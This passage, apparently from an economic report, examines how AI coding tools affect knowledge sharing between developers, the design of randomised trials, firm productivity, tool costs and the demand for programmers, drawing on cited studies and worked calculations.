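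Newcomers may have little choice in how they use the tools. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), a study of interns and junior developers, describes teams that set deadlines on the assumption that developers will use AI, so newcomers rely on it before they know enough to judge its output. These deadlines gain the company little. If AI lets a new hire reach full output in three months, giving her six months to learn the code properly reduces a stable ten-person team's annual capacity by about 1.25%, or about 1.9% including the extra mentoring.

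## Knowledge spillovers between colleagues

A spillover is an effect of one person's work or tool use on a colleague's output or learning. For example, if a new hire asks an agent why the invoicing program rounds tax in two ways, she doesn't interrupt the colleague who knows the reason. He gets more done that afternoon, but he misses the chance to correct her misunderstanding, and nobody nearby overhears the answer.

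Knowledge spillovers differ from teamwork, which colleagues plan, for instance by splitting a feature into tasks. A spillover happens whether or not anyone plans it, and the person who causes it rarely takes it into account. Onboarding lasts a limited time and concerns one newcomer, while spillovers pass between colleagues of any experience for as long as they work together. One activity can involve all three, as when a senior engineer reviews a newcomer's pull request as part of her planned work, helps with onboarding by doing so, and perhaps learns a technique from the code.

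AI tools can cause spillovers that help colleagues and spillovers that harm them.

| What happens | Possible gain for colleagues | Possible loss for colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| An AI tool suggests the practices of the best workers | Weaker developers write better code | The whole team repeats the tool's mistakes |
| A developer writes instructions for her agent | Other people and their agents can use them | Outdated instructions mislead everyone |
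| A developer asks AI instead of a colleague | The colleague keeps his time | Colleagues teach and overhear less |
| An answer stays in a private chat | Fewer messages to read | The next person has to ask again |
| A developer merges more code | More features and tools to build on | More code to review and understand |

### Practices that spread

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that an AI assistant for customer support helped weaker workers most, probably because it passed on the habits of the best ones. Coding tools do this less directly because general AI models learn mostly from public code. They can show a developer the usual way to use a popular library, but not how the best engineer at her company handles the payment system, unless somebody writes that down.

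Coding agents give people a new reason to write things down. The instruction file that an agent reads when it starts might list which tests to run and which folders to leave alone. Suppose a note takes an hour to write and saves ten colleagues ten minutes each. The team gains 40 minutes, but the writer loses an hour, so she probably won't bother. If the same note saves her an hour of correcting her agent, she will write it for her own sake, and her colleagues will benefit too. But instructions for agents tend to leave out the reasons for the rules, so a colleague who reads them may learn what to do but not why.

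Some Microsoft engineers use agents for work that helps their colleagues. Murphy-Hill and colleagues surveyed people who had attended an internal event on agents, and one respondent described updating documentation and "creating tools for our team and others to use". The researchers chose quotes to illustrate common themes, so this one doesn't show how often engineers do such work.

AI use also seems to spread between colleagues. Murphy-Hill and colleagues tracked when Microsoft engineers first opened Copilot CLI and how many people around them had used it in the previous two weeks. An engineer's odds of trying it in a given week were 216% higher if over a quarter of the engineers under the same manager's manager had used it than if none had. Her odds were 82% higher if her own manager had used it, and 54% higher if at least a quarter of the colleagues with whom she regularly exchanged code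 reviews had. Probabilities rise less than odds, so odds that are 216% higher turn a 10% chance into a 26% chance.

The comparison holds the week and the broad division constant, which removes the effect of company-wide enthusiasm. But engineers under one senior manager also share projects, training and management instructions, which could lead them to adopt a tool at the same time without influencing each other.

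Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues found little sign of peer influence in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), a randomised trial of Microsoft's AI assistant for Word, Outlook and Teams with 7,137 workers at 66 large firms. Among workers who received the assistant, having more close coworkers with access barely predicted how often they used it, while their firm explained about a quarter of the variation in use. This suggests that management influences use more than coworkers do. However, few workers in the trial had many coworkers with access, and use of office software may spread differently from use of coding agents.

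### Copilot users and the people they work with

When Copilot went on general sale in June 2022, GitHub gave free access to maintainers whose open-source projects ranked high enough on an internal list. *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024) used regression discontinuity to compare maintainers just inside the cutoff with those just outside it. GitHub kept its ranking formula secret, so maintainers could hardly manipulate their rank, and those near the cutoff fell on one side or the other almost by chance. A jump in behaviour at the cutoff should therefore be the effect of free access.

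Maintainers just inside the cutoff for free access had a 5.4 percentage point higher share of their activity in coding and a 10 point lower share in project management. Project management here mostly means discussing and assigning issues and reviewing other people's pull requests. These maintainers also worked in projects with 17 fewer peers, against a baseline of 22. They asked for fewer reviews but closed issues at a higher rate.

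Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that developers took problems to Copilot that they would otherwise have taken to people, but they couldn't see what anyone asked Copilot. They also offer another possible reason for the fall in the number of peers, which is that maintainers with free access tried about 15 more projects that were new to them and seem to have moved from larger projects to smaller ones. The data also leave out private work, and 45.5% of Copilot use fell in weeks when the developer did nothing in public.

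The size of the effects is hard to believe. GitHub didn't tell maintainers that they qualified, so free access raised the share who ever used Copilot by only about 6 percentage points. Project management was about 40% of activity. If only these extra users changed how they worked, and all of them gave up project management completely, the average would have fallen by about 2.5 points, but the estimated fall was 10. Hoffmann and colleagues think they missed some users, such as people with licences from their employers. That would explain the gap only if these users were much more common on one side of the cutoff. Maintainers on the two sides probably also differed in some way other than access to Copilot. Two other methods gave results in the same direction, so the study is reasonable evidence that Copilot led developers to work more on their own, but poor evidence of how much.

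This finding seems to conflict with Song and colleagues' finding of more discussion per pull request in projects that adopted Copilot. Both could be true if a maintainer with Copilot asks other people for less help while contributors with Copilot send her more code to discuss.

### What engineers learn from sitting together

The best measurements of how much programmers learn from each other come from *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2026), a study of software engineers at a Fortune 500 online retailer from 2019 to 2024. Before the pandemic, some teams sat together and others were split between two buildings a ten-minute walk apart, often because there was no free desk near the team for a new hire. When the offices closed in 2020, everyone worked from home. The researchers used difference-in-differences to compare how feedback changed in the two groups.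 They measured feedback using 174,014 code review comments.

While the offices were open, engineers who sat with their whole team received 23.9% more comments on each change than those on split teams. Most of this advantage disappeared when the offices closed, and sitting together raised feedback by an estimated 18.3%. Comments from people outside the team showed no such pattern, so the teams that sat together probably did not just have work that needed more review.

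Engineers who sat together also asked 48.4% more follow-up questions in online reviews, so talking in person seems to have encouraged written discussion instead of replacing it. But when even one teammate was in another building, colleagues who still sat together exchanged 14.5% less feedback. The firm usually held a meeting online for everyone if one person couldn't attend in person, which probably weakened the contact between the others.

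Most of the benefit went to young engineers and those new to the company. After the firm told staff to come in three days a week, engineers whose teammates were all in the same city were 1.4 percentage points less likely to make a change that had to be undone immediately than engineers on scattered teams. For engineers new to the firm, the gap was 2.7 points. Only 3.5% of all changes failed in this way, so these differences are large.

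Some of the benefit lasted. Engineers who had sat with their team before the pandemic introduced fewer bugs once everyone was at home and receiving similar amounts of feedback. This is weaker evidence than the change in comments, because the firm's data on bugs began only after the offices closed, so the engineers who sat together may have been better from the start, although the researchers compared people of similar age and experience.

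This learning reduced senior engineers' output. While the offices were open, those who sat with their team wrote 0.76 fewer changes a month for the main codebase, at a firm where engineers typically write two. Other companies also benefited from the learning. During the closures, 1.2% of engineers from teams that had sat together left for better jobs each month, against 0.9% from split teams. A firm that pays for all the teaching but keeps only part of the benefit will tend to provide too little teaching.

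An agent that answers a junior's questions could, like distance, give seniors more time to code and juniors less contact with them. But the agent still gives juniors answers, whereas distance took help away without replacing it. The retailer study is therefore better evidence of how much colleagues' help is worth than of how much of it AI would replace.

### Public answers and private ones

Programmers post questions on Stack Overflow and strangers answer them in public, so each answer can help thousands of later readers. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) compared activity there with activity on similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and on mathematics forums, because ChatGPT was less capable at mathematics then. Activity on Stack Overflow fell significantly relative to all of these after ChatGPT appeared in November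 2022. Votes per post stayed about the same, which suggests that the site was not just losing duplicate or poor questions.

Later studies found the same decline. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) counted 157,187 questions with an accepted answer after ChatGPT's release, down 26% from 212,775 before it. Burtch and colleagues, cited in *Beyond Code* (2025), found fewer questions on Stack Overflow but no effect on Reddit, a general discussion site, so a general loss of interest in online forums can't explain the fall.

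Most of the questions that disappeared were easy ones. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, had an AI model rate the difficulty of 54,600 questions from late 2020 to late 2025. Basic questions fell from about 33% of the total before ChatGPT to 6.7% three years after, while advanced questions rose from 15% to 53.8%. Because the total shrank, these shares don't show that people now ask more hard questions in public. The number of advanced questions would have risen only if the total had fallen by less than 72%. The easy questions disappeared mainly from common topics, on which AI models had plenty of training data.

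A company's shared chat channel works much like Stack Overflow, but among colleagues. When a developer asks there how to restart the payment system, the answer stays for the next person who searches. If she asks an agent in a private chat, the next person has to ask again. Almost nothing is lost when any agent can produce the same answer in seconds, but more is lost when the developer spends an hour working out an undocumented fault with the agent and then closes the window. A company can avoid part of this loss by having the agent add the findings to the project's documentation.

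### Whether AI can replace a colleague's help

The fall in questions to other people may be harmless. If AI can give the same help, colleagues can talk less without learning less, and senior engineers get their time back. This argument depends on three claims:

1. Developers who have AI take most of their questions to it.
2. Its answers are as good as a colleague's.
3. Answers are most of what developers get from their colleagues.

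The evidence for the first claim is good for basic questions on well-known subjects, since these are the questions that disappeared from Stack Overflow. Developers see advantages and disadvantages in asking people less. Ferino and colleagues, cited in *When AI Joins the Team!* (2026), list fewer interruptions among the benefits of AI tools and fewer chances for mentoring among the drawbacks.

Whether AI's answers are as good as a colleague's depends on the question. An agent can probably answer questions about a popular library better than anyone on the team. For the company's own code, the usual objection is that much of what a colleague knows is tacit. Strictly, tacit knowledge is what people use but can't put into words, such as a senior engineer's sense that a small change is risky. People also use the term for knowledge that nobody has written down, such as which customer contract explains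 an odd tax rule.

The objection is weaker for knowledge that is merely unwritten, because a company can record it, and using agents gives it a good reason to. AI models can sometimes learn even knowledge that nobody can put into words. They learned to write code in the style that experienced programmers prefer largely from examples, without anyone stating all the rules. But that required an enormous number of examples, and a company may have had only three serious failures of its payment system. The objection is therefore strongest for knowledge of one company's systems and history. It also gets stronger if colleagues talk less, because they then leave fewer records for an agent to read.

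The third claim is the weakest. At the retailer, about half of the extra feedback that engineers got from sitting together came in reviewers' first comments, before any follow-up questions. Outside engineers who rated a sample of the comments judged that 51% explained the reasoning behind a suggestion. A junior who doesn't know that her design is flawed won't ask an agent about it, but a reviewer may point it out. AI reviewers also comment without being asked, but nobody knows whether juniors learn as much from their comments as from a colleague's.

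Colleagues also provide company and encouragement. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) found in a field experiment that people working with AI reported more positive emotions, and it suggests that AI can fill part of a teammate's social role. However, this finding doesn't show that AI can replace other kinds of support, such as a colleague speaking up for you when a project goes wrong.

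AI can probably replace colleagues for questions that any competent programmer could answer, and a company gains when it does. But it is a poor substitute for colleagues who know the company's history or who offer corrections a developer didn't know she needed.

### Why spillovers distort trials

A randomised trial relies on the assumption that one person's tool doesn't affect another person's results. Statisticians call a breach of this assumption interference, and it is likely when researchers randomise individuals within one team.

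Suppose half of a team gets an AI tool and their output rises by 20%. Their colleagues have to review the extra code, so their own output falls by 5%. The trial compares 120 with 95 and reports a gain of 26%, but the team's average output has risen by only 7.5%. (It is a coincidence that Cui and colleagues also found 26%.)

Neither figure measures the gain if everyone gets the tool, which is what a manager wants to know. Suppose the review burden falls equally on everyone and doubles when twice as many people have the tool. Then the tool alone raises a user's output by 25%, but extra reviewing in the trial cuts that gain by 5 points, to 20%. If the whole team had the tool, extra reviewing would cut it by 10 points, to 15%.

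Helpful spillovers distort the result in the opposite direction. If the tool raises its users' output by 20%, and colleagues without it learn from them and produce 5% more, comparing 120 with 105 gives an estimated gain of only 14%.

These spillovers may be small. Heilman and colleagues found that a Microsoft engineer's use of Copilot barely predicted her teammates' output, although gains and losses could have cancelled out. In studies without randomisation, researchers sometimes exclude people with links to AI users from the comparison group. *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025) did this with academic authors and still found large gains in output, but it notes that the check doesn't establish how large any spillover could be.

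A better solution is to randomise whole teams, so that either everyone in a team has the tool or no one does. The measured effect then includes the extra reviewing and shared learning. Cui and colleagues' trials randomised about four in five participants this way. Microsoft randomised 1,130 developers by team and another 616 individually, the electronics manufacturer randomised all 3,054 of its developers by team, and Accenture randomised its 320 individually. Interference between colleagues therefore affects the 26% gain less than it would have if the companies had assigned the tool person by person.

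These trials still provide little evidence on the size of spillovers. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of the developers with access signed up in the first two weeks, and 42.5% had signed up after reminders in February 2023, two months before the trial ended. With so few users in each team, there was little extra code to review and little to learn from colleagues. The manufacturer's 432 teams got access in six weekly groups, according to Cui and colleagues' entry in a trial registry, so the comparison lasted only a few weeks. Agents also produce far more code for colleagues to review than the autocomplete tool in these trials did.

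Randomising by team has two other weaknesses. First, spillovers can cross between teams. At the retailer, one of the two reviewers of a change usually came from outside the author's team, so teams without the tool would do some of the extra reviewing. Second, teammates' output tends to rise and fall together, so each extra teammate adds less information. If the correlation between teammates' output is 0.2 and teams have six people, a trial that randomises teams needs twice as many developers to be as precise as one that randomises individuals.

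To measure spillovers directly, researchers could also randomise how many people in each team get the tool, giving it to nobody in some teams, half the members in others and everyone in the rest. They could then compare people without the tool in the half-equipped teams with people in the teams that had no access. Dillon and colleagues made a weaker version of this comparison by splitting their sample according to how many close coworkers had the assistant, and found no significant differences. But the firms had not randomised that number, and even in the group with more access, only 37% of coworkers had the assistant on average. Dillon and colleagues therefore warn that their trial may have been unable to detect effects on whole teams.

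## Productivity of the firm as a whole

A firm's productivity is the value of what it produces divided by what it uses to produce it. A trial that gives AI tools to whole teams can show whether those teams merge more code, but not whether the company is better off. Premise 3, that developers' gains reach the firm's output, holds only if customers value the extra software at more than it costs to make.

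Researchers usually measure firm productivity as revenue per employee, because companies publish both numbers. Value added per employee is a better measure, because it subtracts what the firm buys from other companies. Suppose a firm of 100 people earns $20 million and spends $4 million on outside goods and services. AI tools raise its revenue to $21 million and cost $1 million. Revenue per employee rises from $200,000 to $210,000, but value added per employee stays at $160,000, because all the extra revenue went to pay for the tools.

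### How a team's gain can disappear

Customers may ignore the extra features, much as the surge in new phone apps has not led people to spend more time on them. In DX's *AI productivity gains*, Abi Noda, the company's chief executive, uses the term "false velocity" for engineers showing off how much they merge while nobody asks whether the product is improving faster. Uber now counts features shipped per engineer instead of pull requests. This is closer to measuring value, but a feature that nobody opens still counts as much as one that wins a customer.

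Competitors can buy the same tools, and competition then passes the gain to customers. This can happen even if prices don't fall. For example, once every invoicing company has added automatic reminders, none of them can charge extra for the feature.

Developers may also spend the time they save on something else. In *State of AI Impact in Engineering*, Reock, DX's deputy technology chief, reports that developers at more than 500 organisations saved over six hours a week by the second quarter of 2026. For a year, the share of their time spent on new features rather than maintenance stayed at 57–58%. Reock infers from this that the saved hours are not turning into new value. But if developers get more done and spend the same share of their time on features, they still build more features. The flat share shows only that AI has not shifted their effort from maintenance to new work.

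Finally, the tools themselves cost money, and their cost is rising fast.

### Break-even on the cost of tools

According to He and colleagues, spending on Claude Code at the company that set out to double its pull requests rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold over the same months, so the token cost per pull request rose about twelvefold, from roughly $1.60 to $19.

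A developer with a $150,000 salary costs a firm about $200,000 a year, or $16,700 a month, including taxes, benefits and equipment. If her work was worth that much before she used the tools, they break even when they raise its value by 5.1%. In July 2025, the break-even increase was 0.25%.

Reviewing the extra pull requests adds to the cost. He et al.'s preferred estimate, that AI raised the number of pull requests to 1.46 times its previous level, implies that about 14 of the 44 a developer opened in April 2026 were due to AI. If each of those 14 takes a colleague half an hour to review, that is seven hours a month.

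| Yearly cost of the developer | Break-even gain at $42 a month | At $856 a month | At $856 plus seven hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 0.3% | 5.1% | 9.5% |
| $80,000 | 0.6% | 12.8% | 17.2% |

For the more expensive developer, each extra pull request costs about $113 in tokens and review, while an ordinary one costs about $550 of her time. The tools pay for themselves if an extra pull request is worth at least a fifth of an ordinary one. That condition is easy to meet unless most of the extra pull requests add features nobody uses or repair earlier AI-written code. But He and colleagues treat the token bill as a lower bound on the cost, because it excludes spending on Cursor and engineers' time.

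The calculation also averages the return over all the spending, and the last dollars probably buy less than the first. If doubling token use raised commits by only about 10% here, as at JetBrains, and each commit kept its value, doubling the $856 bill would buy about $1,670 of extra work. A second doubling would barely pay for itself, and a third would lose money. The company's bill doubled more than four times in nine months.

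### Pull requests at 400 companies

The company in the doubling case is one of the keenest adopters of AI. *AI and engineering velocity*, by DX's founder, Noda, covers a wider sample of more than 400 companies, tracked from November 2024 to February 2026. AI use rose by 65% on average, and the median company's pull request throughput rose by 7.76%. DX's *New data* reports that most companies gained 5–15%, and that even at the 90th percentile the gain was about 44%. The often-quoted figure of 10% comes from an earlier DX analysis, *AI productivity gains are 10%, not 10x*, which found a gain of 9.97% after excluding teams that set pull request targets for individual engineers.

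DX chose companies with over 100 engineers where more than 75% of developers used AI each month, and left out those that had gone through a merger, a stock-market listing or a major regulatory change. It compared each company with its own past. When DX instead compared individuals, daily AI users merged 60% more pull requests than non-users. Many developers already had the tools in 2024, so the 8% does not measure the effect of going from no AI to full use. Even so, much of the gap between 8% and 60% probably arises because daily users already coded more.

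The study has no comparison group, so it attributes the effects of any other change over those 16 months, including layoffs and reorganisations, to AI. DX also reports the mean gain inconsistently, as 13.1% in one place and about 11% in another.

Noda finds it puzzling that developers report saving time while throughput barely rises. The two observations may be nearly consistent. Reock puts the average saving in early 2026 at 3.9 hours a week. A developer who saves 3.9 of 40 hours and spends them on her usual mix of work gets through about 11% more, which is within the range that most companies achieved. Some of that saving predates November 2024, so the expected rise in throughput over the study is smaller.

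The 8% may already be out of date. In Reock's newer data, median throughput rose by 37% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, from 1.42 to 1.94 pull requests per engineer per week, with most of the rise in the last two quarters. This sample includes small organisations, which gained most. DX also weighted these pull requests by size and complexity, and their average size nearly doubled, so wordier AI-written code may have inflated the throughput figure. Atlassian's *Reimagining software development around an AI-native SDLC* reports a 19% gain in merged pull requests in projects that adopted the company's own coding agent, using projects without it as a comparison group.

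A company that paid $856 per developer per month for an 8% gain would recover its spending only if each extra pull request were worth at least two-thirds as much as an ordinary one, not counting the time spent on review. Most companies pay far less. The median organisation in Reock's data spent about $44,000 on AI in the second quarter of 2026, up from $1,500 three quarters earlier. For a company with 100 engineers, that is about $150 per engineer per month, which a 1% gain would cover.

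### What executives report

None of these studies measures revenue. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. It surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Although 69% of their firms used AI, 89% of the executives said it had made no difference to sales per employee over the previous three years. The average reported effect was 0.29% overall and 0.8% among British firms in information and communications, the sector that includes software companies.

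These averages are rough. Executives chose from five categories, and the researchers counted every gain above 5% as 7.5%, so a software firm that had become 30% more productive would barely move the average. The survey also covers every kind of AI, from robots to image generators, and much of its three-year window predates coding agents.

Most firms would see little effect on sales per employee even if their programmers had become much faster. If developers account for 5% of a firm's costs and become 30% more productive, the firm's overall productivity rises by about 1.5%, which an executive can't easily tell from an ordinary good year. At a software company where developers account for 40% of costs, the same gain would raise overall productivity by about 12%, which should be visible. The survey is therefore weak evidence against a gain in programmers' productivity, but reasonable evidence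 that such a gain has not yet transformed ordinary firms.

The same executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, with slightly smaller workforces. British information and communications firms expect 2.8%. Yotzov and colleagues show that the panel's forecasts of sales and employment are usually accurate, but estimating how much of a firm's sales growth comes from AI is harder, and the survey has no track record on it.

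Data from large listed companies are no more encouraging. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds that heavier adopters of AI did not consistently earn more revenue per employee between 2016 and 2025. It suggests that, outside the technology sector, firms with less productive staff may be more inclined to adopt AI, which would hide a gain. Yotzov and colleagues found the opposite in Britain, where more productive firms were more likely to use AI. If that is also true of large American companies, heavy adopters should have higher revenue per employee even if AI does nothing for them, so the lack of a clear gap would be stronger evidence against a gain from AI. But the S&P 500 study, too, measures AI use across the whole firm, and a company can adopt AI widely in marketing while its engineers hardly use it.

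### The productivity J-curve

Productivity gains could still come, even though results so far are weak. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argued in 2021 that technologies with many uses, such as computers, tend to lower measured productivity before they raise it. Firms have to train people and redesign their work before they benefit from a new technology. This takes staff time, but accountants don't record the improved ways of working as output because firms don't sell them. On a graph, measured productivity falls and then rises above where it started, forming a J shape.

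Suppose a software firm of 100 people earns $200,000 per employee. For a year, ten of them build automated tests, write instructions for agents and retrain colleagues, while AI makes the other 90 people 8% more productive. After that year, the ten return to making and selling software, and all 100 are 20% more productive than at the start.

| | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| People making and selling software | 100 | 90 | 100 |
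| People reorganising the work | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Revenue | $20.0m | $19.4m | $24.0m |
| Revenue per employee | $200,000 | $194,400 | $240,000 |
| The same, counting the reorganisation as output | $200,000 | $214,400 | $240,000 |

The firm's accounts show productivity falling by 3% and then rising by 23%. If we also count the ten people's work as an investment, valued at what they would otherwise have earned the firm, productivity rises by 7% and then by 12%. The accounts understate growth at first because they omit this investment, and overstate it later, when the firm benefits from the unrecorded work.

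Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed 734 American financial executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026). The executives' estimates of AI's effect on revenue and headcount imply that it raised revenue per employee by 0.6% in 2025. When asked directly about output per worker, they gave higher figures, which roughly matched the 1.8% rise in revenue per employee implied by their forecasts for 2026. Baslandze and colleagues think that revenue is lagging behind real improvements. However, the same executives made the 2026 forecasts, so the figures could equally match because executives who are optimistic about AI gave high estimates for both.

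The J-curve also requires a large hidden investment, and most firms don't seem to be making one. The median large firm in this survey planned to spend $258 per employee on AI in 2026, and over half of large firms' AI spending goes on subscriptions, services and training. Those budgets leave out the hours that staff spend changing how they work, so a J-curve is still possible. But a firm that has bought chatbot subscriptions without reorganising any of its work has made no hidden investment that could pay off later.

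### Telling a delayed gain from an absent one

Anyone can explain a disappointing result by saying that the gain is still to come, so the J-curve is useful only if its predictions could turn out to be wrong. If it is right, firms that reorganise should pull ahead of similar firms that only buy the tools, and those that reorganise earlier should pull ahead sooner. If revenue per employee instead rises at the same time in both groups, the cause is probably something else, such as a good year for the industry.

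Before revenue rises, planned features should also reach customers sooner, and more customers should use them and renew their contracts. In early data, Reock reports double-digit rises in how often most kinds of organisation release software, but the share of developers satisfied with how fast their team delivers has stayed between 67% and 70%. Neither measure shows whether customers are getting more value.

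Yotzov and colleagues plan to repeat their survey twice a year, and their respondents expect gains by about the end of 2028. If nine in ten executives still report no effect then, a delay will be a poor explanation for the lack of gains at ordinary firms, though perhaps not at those that began to reorganise late.

If firms pass a productivity gain on to customers, it never appears in company accounts. It shows up in industry figures that adjust for prices, such as Bessen's, in which output per developer has been rising. AI is only one possible cause of that rise, but the rise makes it less likely that programmers' gains have vanished altogether.

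### Anthropic's 45-fold rise in code

Anthropic reported in an October 2026 filing for its stock-market listing that its engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026). The figure is good evidence that a company can now produce and absorb far more code per person than it could two years ago. It also supports the claim by Fiona Fung, who manages the Claude Code team, that "Coding is no longer the bottleneck" (quoted in Richmond, 2026, *Anthropic Technical Expert*).

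The 45-fold figure in the filing is not evidence that Anthropic's engineers are 45 times as productive. If coding takes 30% of an engineer's time and becomes 45 times as fast, Amdahl's law gives a 42% rise in output. The gain is probably larger, because the engineers also use AI for other parts of their job, but output could rise close to 45-fold only if AI sped up almost everything they do. In a survey of 132 Anthropic engineers in late 2025, respondents reported a 50% gain in productivity, while pull requests per engineer per day had risen by 67%, according to O'Reilly. Code volume has grown a great deal since then, so these results don't contradict the filing, but engineers' own estimates were modest less than a year before it.

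Lines of code are also a poor unit, because AI makes it easy to write code for an experiment and throw it away. The research group Epoch AI tried a better one on the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, by asking three AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each merged change. On a small but growing share of days, a contributor merged work that would have taken more than an estimated 24 hours without AI. If Anthropic's engineers were 45 times as productive, each would do 360 hours' worth of work in a normal eight-hour day. Codex is a different company's project, and hours of effort are not the same as value, but the gap is very large.

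Anthropic's revenue also grew roughly twelvefold in a year, from about $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to about $17.0 billion in the same quarter of 2026. The 2026 figure is from the research firm Sacra, and the 2025 figure combines Sacra's data with the half-year revenue in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*. But Anthropic's sales depend on how good its models are, how many customers want them and how much computing power it can buy. If its engineers had built the same models with a tenth of the code, it would probably have sold about as much.

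Current revenue could also understate the code's value. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a plan for "closing the loop", in which AI does the research that produces better AI. Code written for that purpose is an investment in future models, so the J-curve could apply to Anthropic more than to most firms.

A more informative measure would compare the engineer-hours and computing costs of similar Anthropic projects in 2024 and 2026. Computing costs matter because Anthropic runs its own models at cost, while a customer working the same way would pay the market price for every token.

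## Why higher productivity can raise or lower the demand for programmers

Suppose firms get the full benefit of developers' productivity gains, and each programmer produces 30% more software that customers want. The industry then needs fewer programmers only if demand for software grows by less than 30%.

Higher productivity has two opposite effects on the number of programmers. Each unit of software takes fewer hours of work, so firms need fewer people to make a given amount (the displacement effect). Software also becomes cheaper, so customers buy more of it and firms need more people (the output effect). *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) describes a third channel, in which AI changes how a firm divides tasks among its jobs.

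### The simplest case

Let *Q* be the amount of software customers buy in a year and *a* the amount one programmer produces. The number of programmers is *N* = *Q*/*a*. AI multiplies *a* by a factor *A*.

1. Each unit of software takes 1/A as much work as before.
2. If programmers' pay is the only cost and prices follow costs, the price also falls to 1/A of its old level.
3. Customers buy A^ε times as much, where ε (epsilon) is the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent.
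4. The number of programmers is multiplied by A^ε/A, which equals A^(ε−1).

With a 30% gain, A is 1.3 and the price falls by 23%. If ε is 1.5, customers buy 48% more software, and employment rises by 14%. If ε is 0.5, they buy only 14% more, and employment falls by 12%. If ε is 1, employment stays the same. In this example, all revenue goes to programmers' pay, so the number of programmers equals customers' total spending on software divided by the wage. Employment therefore rises only if customers spend more on software in total once it is cheaper. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, compares this to the Jevons paradox, named after Jevons, who observed that Britain burned more coal after steam engines became more efficient.

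The formula relies on several assumptions:

- Programmers' time is the only cost of software, and the AI tools are free.
- Firms pass the whole saving on to customers.
- Wages stay the same, and firms can hire as many programmers as they want at that wage.
- Customers respond at once, with the same elasticity at every price, and nothing else changes their demand.
- AI speeds up all of a programmer's work equally.
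- The job needs the same skills as before, and only programmers make software.

### When programmers are only part of the cost

Software companies also pay for sales staff, customer support, servers and offices. Suppose a product costs $100 to make and sell, $50 of which goes to programmers, and AI doesn't change the other $50. If programmers become 30% more productive, their part of the cost falls to about $38.50 and the total to $88.50. If the company passes on the full saving, the price falls by just under 12%, but each unit takes 23% less programming work. Customers would have to buy 30% more to keep the demand for programmers unchanged, which requires a price elasticity of demand of about 2.1.

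| Price elasticity | Change in employment if programmers are the whole cost | If they are half the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −23% | −23% |
| 0.5 | −12% | −18% |
| 1 | 0% | −13% |
| 1.5 | +14% | −8% |
| 2 | +30% | −2% |
| 3 | +69% | +11% |

The break-even elasticity also rises with the size of the productivity gain. If programmers are half the cost of software, the price can't fall by more than half, however productive they become, while the work per unit can fall almost to zero. At an elasticity of 3, employment peaks about 19% above its starting level when productivity has doubled, returns to that level when productivity has risen about 4.2-fold, and keeps falling after that. An industry could therefore employ more programmers in the early years of AI and fewer later, even if customers' tastes don't change.

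### Prices, wages and time

If firms keep half of the saving as profit, the price falls by the same 12% as in the half-cost example, and the right-hand column of the table applies. The cost of AI also limits how far the price falls. By April 2026, the company that set out to double its pull requests was spending about 5% as much on tokens per developer as a $200,000-a-year developer costs, or about $10,000 a year. With that added cost and an elasticity of 1.5, a 30% productivity gain raises employment by 6% instead of 14%.

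Wage changes reduce both job gains and job losses. If firms want more programmers than they can find, wages rise, so software prices fall by less than they otherwise would and firms add fewer jobs. If firms want fewer programmers, wages fall, and firms keep some jobs they would otherwise have cut.

Customers also need time to respond. A firm can stop hiring within weeks of a productivity gain, but a hospital that can now afford its own scheduling system still has to realize that, find the money and commission the work. Crane and Soto, economists at the US Federal Reserve Board, write in *AI and Coder Employment* (2026) that they think the output effect is more likely in the long run, once businesses have had time to adapt and develop new products. Employment could therefore fall at first even if demand is elastic enough to raise it eventually.

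### How much more software people buy when it gets cheaper

There seems to be no reliable estimate of the price elasticity of demand for software as a whole. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) treats whether cheaper production will expand demand more than proportionally as an open question. The elasticity is hard to estimate because software has no natural unit, and new versions tend to be better products, not the same product at a lower price.

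Bessen's growth rates for 2022 to 2025 are 9.3% a year for software output and 6.0% for output per developer. If software prices fell in step with productivity and nothing else raised demand, the price elasticity of demand is roughly 1.5. If programmers account for only half the cost of software, prices fell more slowly and the elasticity is about 3. But other things probably did raise demand, such as economic growth and companies moving more of their work online. If they accounted for 3.3 points of the yearly growth in output, the first estimate drops to 1. The calculation therefore gives only a loose upper limit on the elasticity.

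*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the short-run price elasticity of demand for language models is just above one, and concludes that there is limited scope for a Jevons paradox. But language models are an input to software, not software itself, and short-run responses tend to be smaller than long-run ones. *Computers and Packaged Software* (Lu, Thompson and Tu) studied US purchases from 1992 to 2003 and found that packaged software was a luxury for households but a necessity for firms, meaning that firms' purchases grew more slowly than their incomes. These are income elasticities, which don't measure how purchases respond to prices.

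Demand probably differs between kinds of software. The surge in new phone apps has brought little extra use, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect much more room for growth in business software, which can take over processes that people now do by hand. They also contrast software with food. Farm employment collapsed as farming became more productive because people can eat only so much, whereas the amount of software has grown a millionfold. A modern car runs on about a hundred million lines of code.

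That growth suggests that demand is far from its limit. But it is poor evidence of how customers respond to software prices, because much of it came from cheaper computers, phones and networks, which created new places to run software.

### Cloth, steel and software

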